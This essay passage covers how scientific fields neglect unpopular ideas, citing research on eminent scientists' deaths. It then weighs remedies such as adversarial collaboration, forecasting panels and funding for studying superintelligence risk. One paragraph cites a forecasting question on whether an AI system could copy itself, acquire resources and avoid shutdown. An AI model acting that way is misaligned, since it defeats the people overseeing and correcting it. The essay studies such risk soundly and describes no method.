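The physicist Max Planck thought that new truths become accepted because their opponents die. The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. Using software that compares keywords, titles and abstracts, they defined 3,076 narrow subfields around these researchers' recent papers. They then compared these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent researchers were still alive, and measured how the number of papers in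 each group changed after the death.

| Papers in the subfield after the star's death | Change relative to comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| By the star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, counting only the most-cited 1% of papers | About +38% |

Most of the additional papers came from people who had worked on other subjects, rather than from the star's old rivals. These papers drew on different literature and more recent ideas, but they generally did not overturn the star's beliefs.

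The stars had apparently not been blocking outsiders directly, since only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judge government grant applications in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to deter outsiders, because the increase in outsiders' work after a star's death was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist. The increase also seemed smaller where the star's collaborators still had influence over grants and journals, though that evidence is weaker.

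A field can discourage a line of work without anyone suppressing it. If a few respected professors consider a question silly, newcomers can decide to avoid it without being told to. "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" found that after eminent life scientists died prematurely, publications in their subfields by researchers who had not collaborated with them rose by 8.6%. That increase is modest, and the paper warns against applying its numbers to sciences organised differently. The history of AI also fits poorly with Planck's remark that new ideas prevail because their opponents die rather than change their minds, since Hinton and Bengio, two of the field's most eminent figures, did change theirs.

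### Which remedies would have worked in 2009?

A field can do more than wait for its older researchers to die and be replaced by younger ones with different views. A remedy would have worked for superintelligence risk in 2009 only if it had left at least a small group of mainstream researchers working on the problem, which is much easier than convincing the whole field.

**Commissioned reviews** have a mixed record. After the cold fusion announcement, the US Department of Energy appointed a panel that visited laboratories and reported within the year. It found no convincing evidence and recommended against a special programme, but was open to modest funding for well-designed experiments. The AAAI panel, another commissioned review, had no laboratories to visit and did not recognise that AI researchers were neglecting an important claim.

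Different rules for the AAAI panel might have helped. If AAAI had invited a few advocates of the risk arguments, required the panel to name the step it rejected, and printed any dissent, readers would have learned that McAllester disagreed and that the experts had no agreed answer. That might have led a few readers to work on the subject, though they would still have needed funding.

**Adversarial collaboration**, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered, looks like a natural solution for two sides who talk past each other. As *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* describes it, the opponents state exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle it, gather that evidence together and publish whatever they find.

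In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. The participants read background material, argued online and by video, and searched for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

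At the start of the debate, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The debate itself caused little of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that AI risk had received from politicians and the public after GPT-4.

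Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would beat people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

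One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether an organisation such as METR would report, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theory but said that demonstrations of this kind would shift their views.

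The study was small, and the organisers chose people who strongly disagreed. Open Philanthropy, which paid for it, also helped find the concerned participants. But most scientists who try adversarial collaboration on other subjects don't report a clear change of mind either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

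Using the method in 2009 would probably not have changed anyone's mind, but it could have produced a list of warning signs, which would have been useful once systems began to show them. It might also have shown that people agreed more about what to do than about how likely the danger was. One sceptic in the 2023 study said that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity dies.

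**Repeated forecasting panels** let researchers see who is usually right and notice when events move faster than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. That weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' lack of alarm about AI, though people who misjudged test scores could still be right about extinction. The institute's regular expert panel began only in November 2025, with 339 members (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

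Such a panel would not have caught the AI case in 2009. It would probably have repeated the result of the 2006 Dartmouth vote, where most researchers thought such machines very distant or impossible. It would have been useful a few years later, when neural networks began to beat expectations. If someone had repeated Michie's 1972 takeover question every five years, the field would at least have known how many of its members were worried.

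**Funding for unpopular questions** addresses the problem Zuckerman and Lederberg noticed, that few scientists can risk failure. Lederberg could risk it in 1946 because he was a medical student and didn't need a publishable thesis. With the techniques he used, only about 5% of strains of his bacterium would have shown any exchange of genes. Tatum was well established and could spare a little time and money for an experiment that was unlikely to work. Doctoral students and young professors do most research, and they have neither advantage.

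Some evidence suggests that long-term funding helps. A 2011 study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and a co-author compared biologists on long grants that tolerate early failure with similar biologists on ordinary government grants. Those with the long grants produced more highly cited papers, but also more that were rarely cited. Revisiting a discredited idea can also be useful. From 2015, Google funded about thirty researchers to re-examine cold fusion. They found no sign of it, but developed better instruments and methods.

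Funding would have been the most likely of these remedies to work in 2009. The AAAI panel had already named research it thought worth doing, and lacked only someone to organise and pay for it. At $10,000 a month per researcher, $1 million a year would have supported about eight people, more than were then working on the problem full-time. Researchers did apply when Elon Musk funded such work in 2015, although the subject was more respectable by then.

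It is hard to choose which neglected claims to investigate. If only 2% of outsiders' promising claims are right, a funder who spends $1 million on each will spend about $50 million for every correct one. That would be too much for most surprising results in chemistry, but a small amount to spend on a real danger to everyone alive, provided the work helps.
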